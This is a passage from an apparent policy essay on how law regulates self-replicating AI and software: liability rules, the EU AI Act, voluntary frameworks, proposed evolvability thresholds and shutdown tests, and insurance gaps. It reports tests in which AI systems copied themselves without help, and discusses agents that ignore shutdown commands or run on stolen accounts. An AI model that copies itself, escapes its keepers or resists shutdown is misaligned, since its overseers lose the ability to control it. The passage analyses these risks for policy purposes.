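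Animal law is another possible model. Keepers of wild animals are generally strictly liable for harm the animals do, whereas keepers of domestic animals are often liable without fault only if they knew the particular animal was dangerous. In 2010 Richard Kelley and colleagues proposed treating some robots like domesticated animals. That might suit a robot vacuum cleaner, but it would be a poor rule for replicators, because a keeper often learns of the danger only from the first incident, and by then an escaped program may have made many copies. Someone who agrees with Boudry that current AI is domesticated could still support the wild-animal rule for systems that can reproduce without their keepers.

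Engineered organisms may be the closest comparison. The EU directive leaves in place national laws that make operators liable for damage caused by the properties of genetically engineered organisms, in some cases even when the operators were not at fault. It has no equivalent passage for self-replicating software.

### Rules on self-copying

The liability rules apply to harm after it has happened, and none of them mentions self-copying. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists models that copy themselves among the possible risks of the most capable general-purpose models. This is in Recital 110, part of the Act's introductory text, which helps to interpret the law but creates no duties. Article 55 is binding and requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act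 rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement of the Act began on 2 August 2026.

The Act does not prohibit self-copying, and its duties may not cover smaller models that can copy themselves. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is six calculations per parameter for each token of training text, so a model with 14 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens would need about 1.5 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth of the threshold. One of the systems that copied themselves in the Fudan tests used a model of about that size. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk, but it would have to do so case by case.

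The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they meet these duties. Signatories must assess risks including loss of control, and the code lists self-replication among the capabilities to consider. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign.

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing signed a nonbinding statement proposing several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This is stricter than a ban on unapproved copying because it rules out the ability itself. Some open-weight models have arguably crossed that line by copying themselves without help in tests, and nobody can remove the ability from models that people have already downloaded.

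AI developers' safety frameworks have tended to give self-copying less prominence over time. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, treated early signs of autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the October 2024 version replaced this with thresholds for AI research and a checkpoint for autonomous work. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented hardware, but the February 2025 version dropped it. In April 2025, OpenAI put autonomous replication in a category for further research, without the capability thresholds it set for biological, chemical and cyber risks. The companies may have had good reasons for these changes, since skill at AI research may be a more urgent danger. But they can revise their frameworks whenever they like, and they made these changes before the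 successful copying in the Palisade and Toronto tests.

| Rule | What it does about self-copying | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Punishes unauthorised access and intentional damage, whether or not the program copies itself | Binding |
| EU product liability directive | Makes manufacturers pay for some harm from software that changes | Binding through national law |
| EU AI Act | Lists self-copying as a possible risk, and requires some developers to assess and reduce systemic risks | Duties binding, recital not |
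| EU code of practice | Lists self-replication among the capabilities to consider | Voluntary |
| Beijing statement | Opposes the ability to self-copy without human approval and help | Voluntary |
| Developers' frameworks | Differ by company and version | Voluntary |

Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI has required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. This makes their promises about self-copying partly enforceable, but each company still decides most of what it promises.

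### Rana and Singh's thresholds

Rana and Singh argue that existing rules are based mainly on what a model can do and how people intend to use it, and so may not cover the point at which a system becomes an evolving population. Their July 2026 letter, part of the dispute that followed Müller and colleagues' paper, proposes an "evolvability risk assessment" of five properties, which the table applies to two systems from earlier sections.

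| Property | Shai-Hulud worm | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Creates copies or new instances by itself | Yes | Yes, inside the experiment |
| Changes persist in later versions | Copies carry the same code | Yes, through the archive |
| Produces variation | No, programmers wrote the new versions | Yes, it rewrites its own code |
| Faces selection | Defenders remove copies, but there are no variants to choose between | Yes, through coding tests |
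| Has access to outside systems | Yes | Limited by isolation |

The Shai-Hulud worm did far more harm to outsiders than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which comes much closer to evolving. Assessing how capable a system is of evolving is therefore useful as a warning of what it might become, but cannot replace rules against ordinary worms.

Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep lineage records covering instructions, memory, tools, additions to the model, merged models, the models used to score behaviour, and settings. This is much broader than a record of model versions, and rightly so, since an agent can change its behaviour while its model stays the same. Before release, a system would also have to meet several conditions:

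- It cannot acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision.
- Every variant carries a signature that somebody can revoke.
- It runs in an isolated environment, and an independent log records its high-risk actions.
- It passes shutdown tests, set in advance, under conditions that differ from those of its training.

Blocking agents from acquiring cloud computing is probably the most useful of these, because it limits where an agent can run as well as what it does. A cloud company could refuse to open an account unless a person confirmed it. This would not stop an agent that used stolen accounts, and Parks used false identities to obtain millions of dollars' worth of computing. Revocation is also limited, because it works only on hosts that check signatures before running a program.

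Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but their conditions contain no numbers. They do not specify how many shutdown tests a system must pass or how often it may fail. These numbers matter because an agent that passed 300 independent tests without a failure could still ignore one shutdown command in 100. A regulator could set a maximum failure rate under stated conditions, as the NIH guidelines do for engineered bacteria, though an AI agent's past failure rate may be a poor guide to its future one. The duties would also fall only on developers who submit to an assessment, so they would not cover people who release worms.

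### Losses that nobody has to pay for

Every liability rule depends on the victim finding a defendant who can pay. If the author of a worm is unknown, victims may still have a claim against someone who made the infection possible. Under the EU directive, weak security can make a product defective, and the manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a criminal exploited the weakness. The owner of an infected camera could therefore claim if the infection destroyed her personal data. But Mirai mainly harmed websites, network companies and their customers, and the directive mostly excludes their losses. Device owners lost an average of $13.50, which would be too little to sue over even if it were covered.

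A different problem arises when a defendant can be found but cannot pay for the harm. Suppose a company with $1 million in assets runs an experiment that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 million of harm. A safeguard costing $50,000 would halve that chance and save other people $500,000 on average. Under strict liability alone, the company can still lose at most $1 million, so the safeguard lowers its expected payment only from $10,000 to $5,000, and the company has no financial reason to buy it. Compulsory insurance for the full $100 million would give the company a reason, because the insurer would charge about $500,000 less if the company bought the safeguard. The requirement would also prevent companies that could not afford the insurance from running the experiment.

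Insurance of this kind covers only people who ask for permission, so it would not cover a criminal, an anonymous hobbyist or an agent that has run on stolen accounts for so long that nobody can tell which developer it came from. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for cases where no liable person exists or those liable are insolvent, preferably without public money. A member state could fund such a scheme with a small levy on software companies. But the article covers only individuals who suffer damage from a defective product. A family might be compensated for its lost photographs, while a company that spent a week removing copies, or a town whose network slowed down, would still bear the whole cost.
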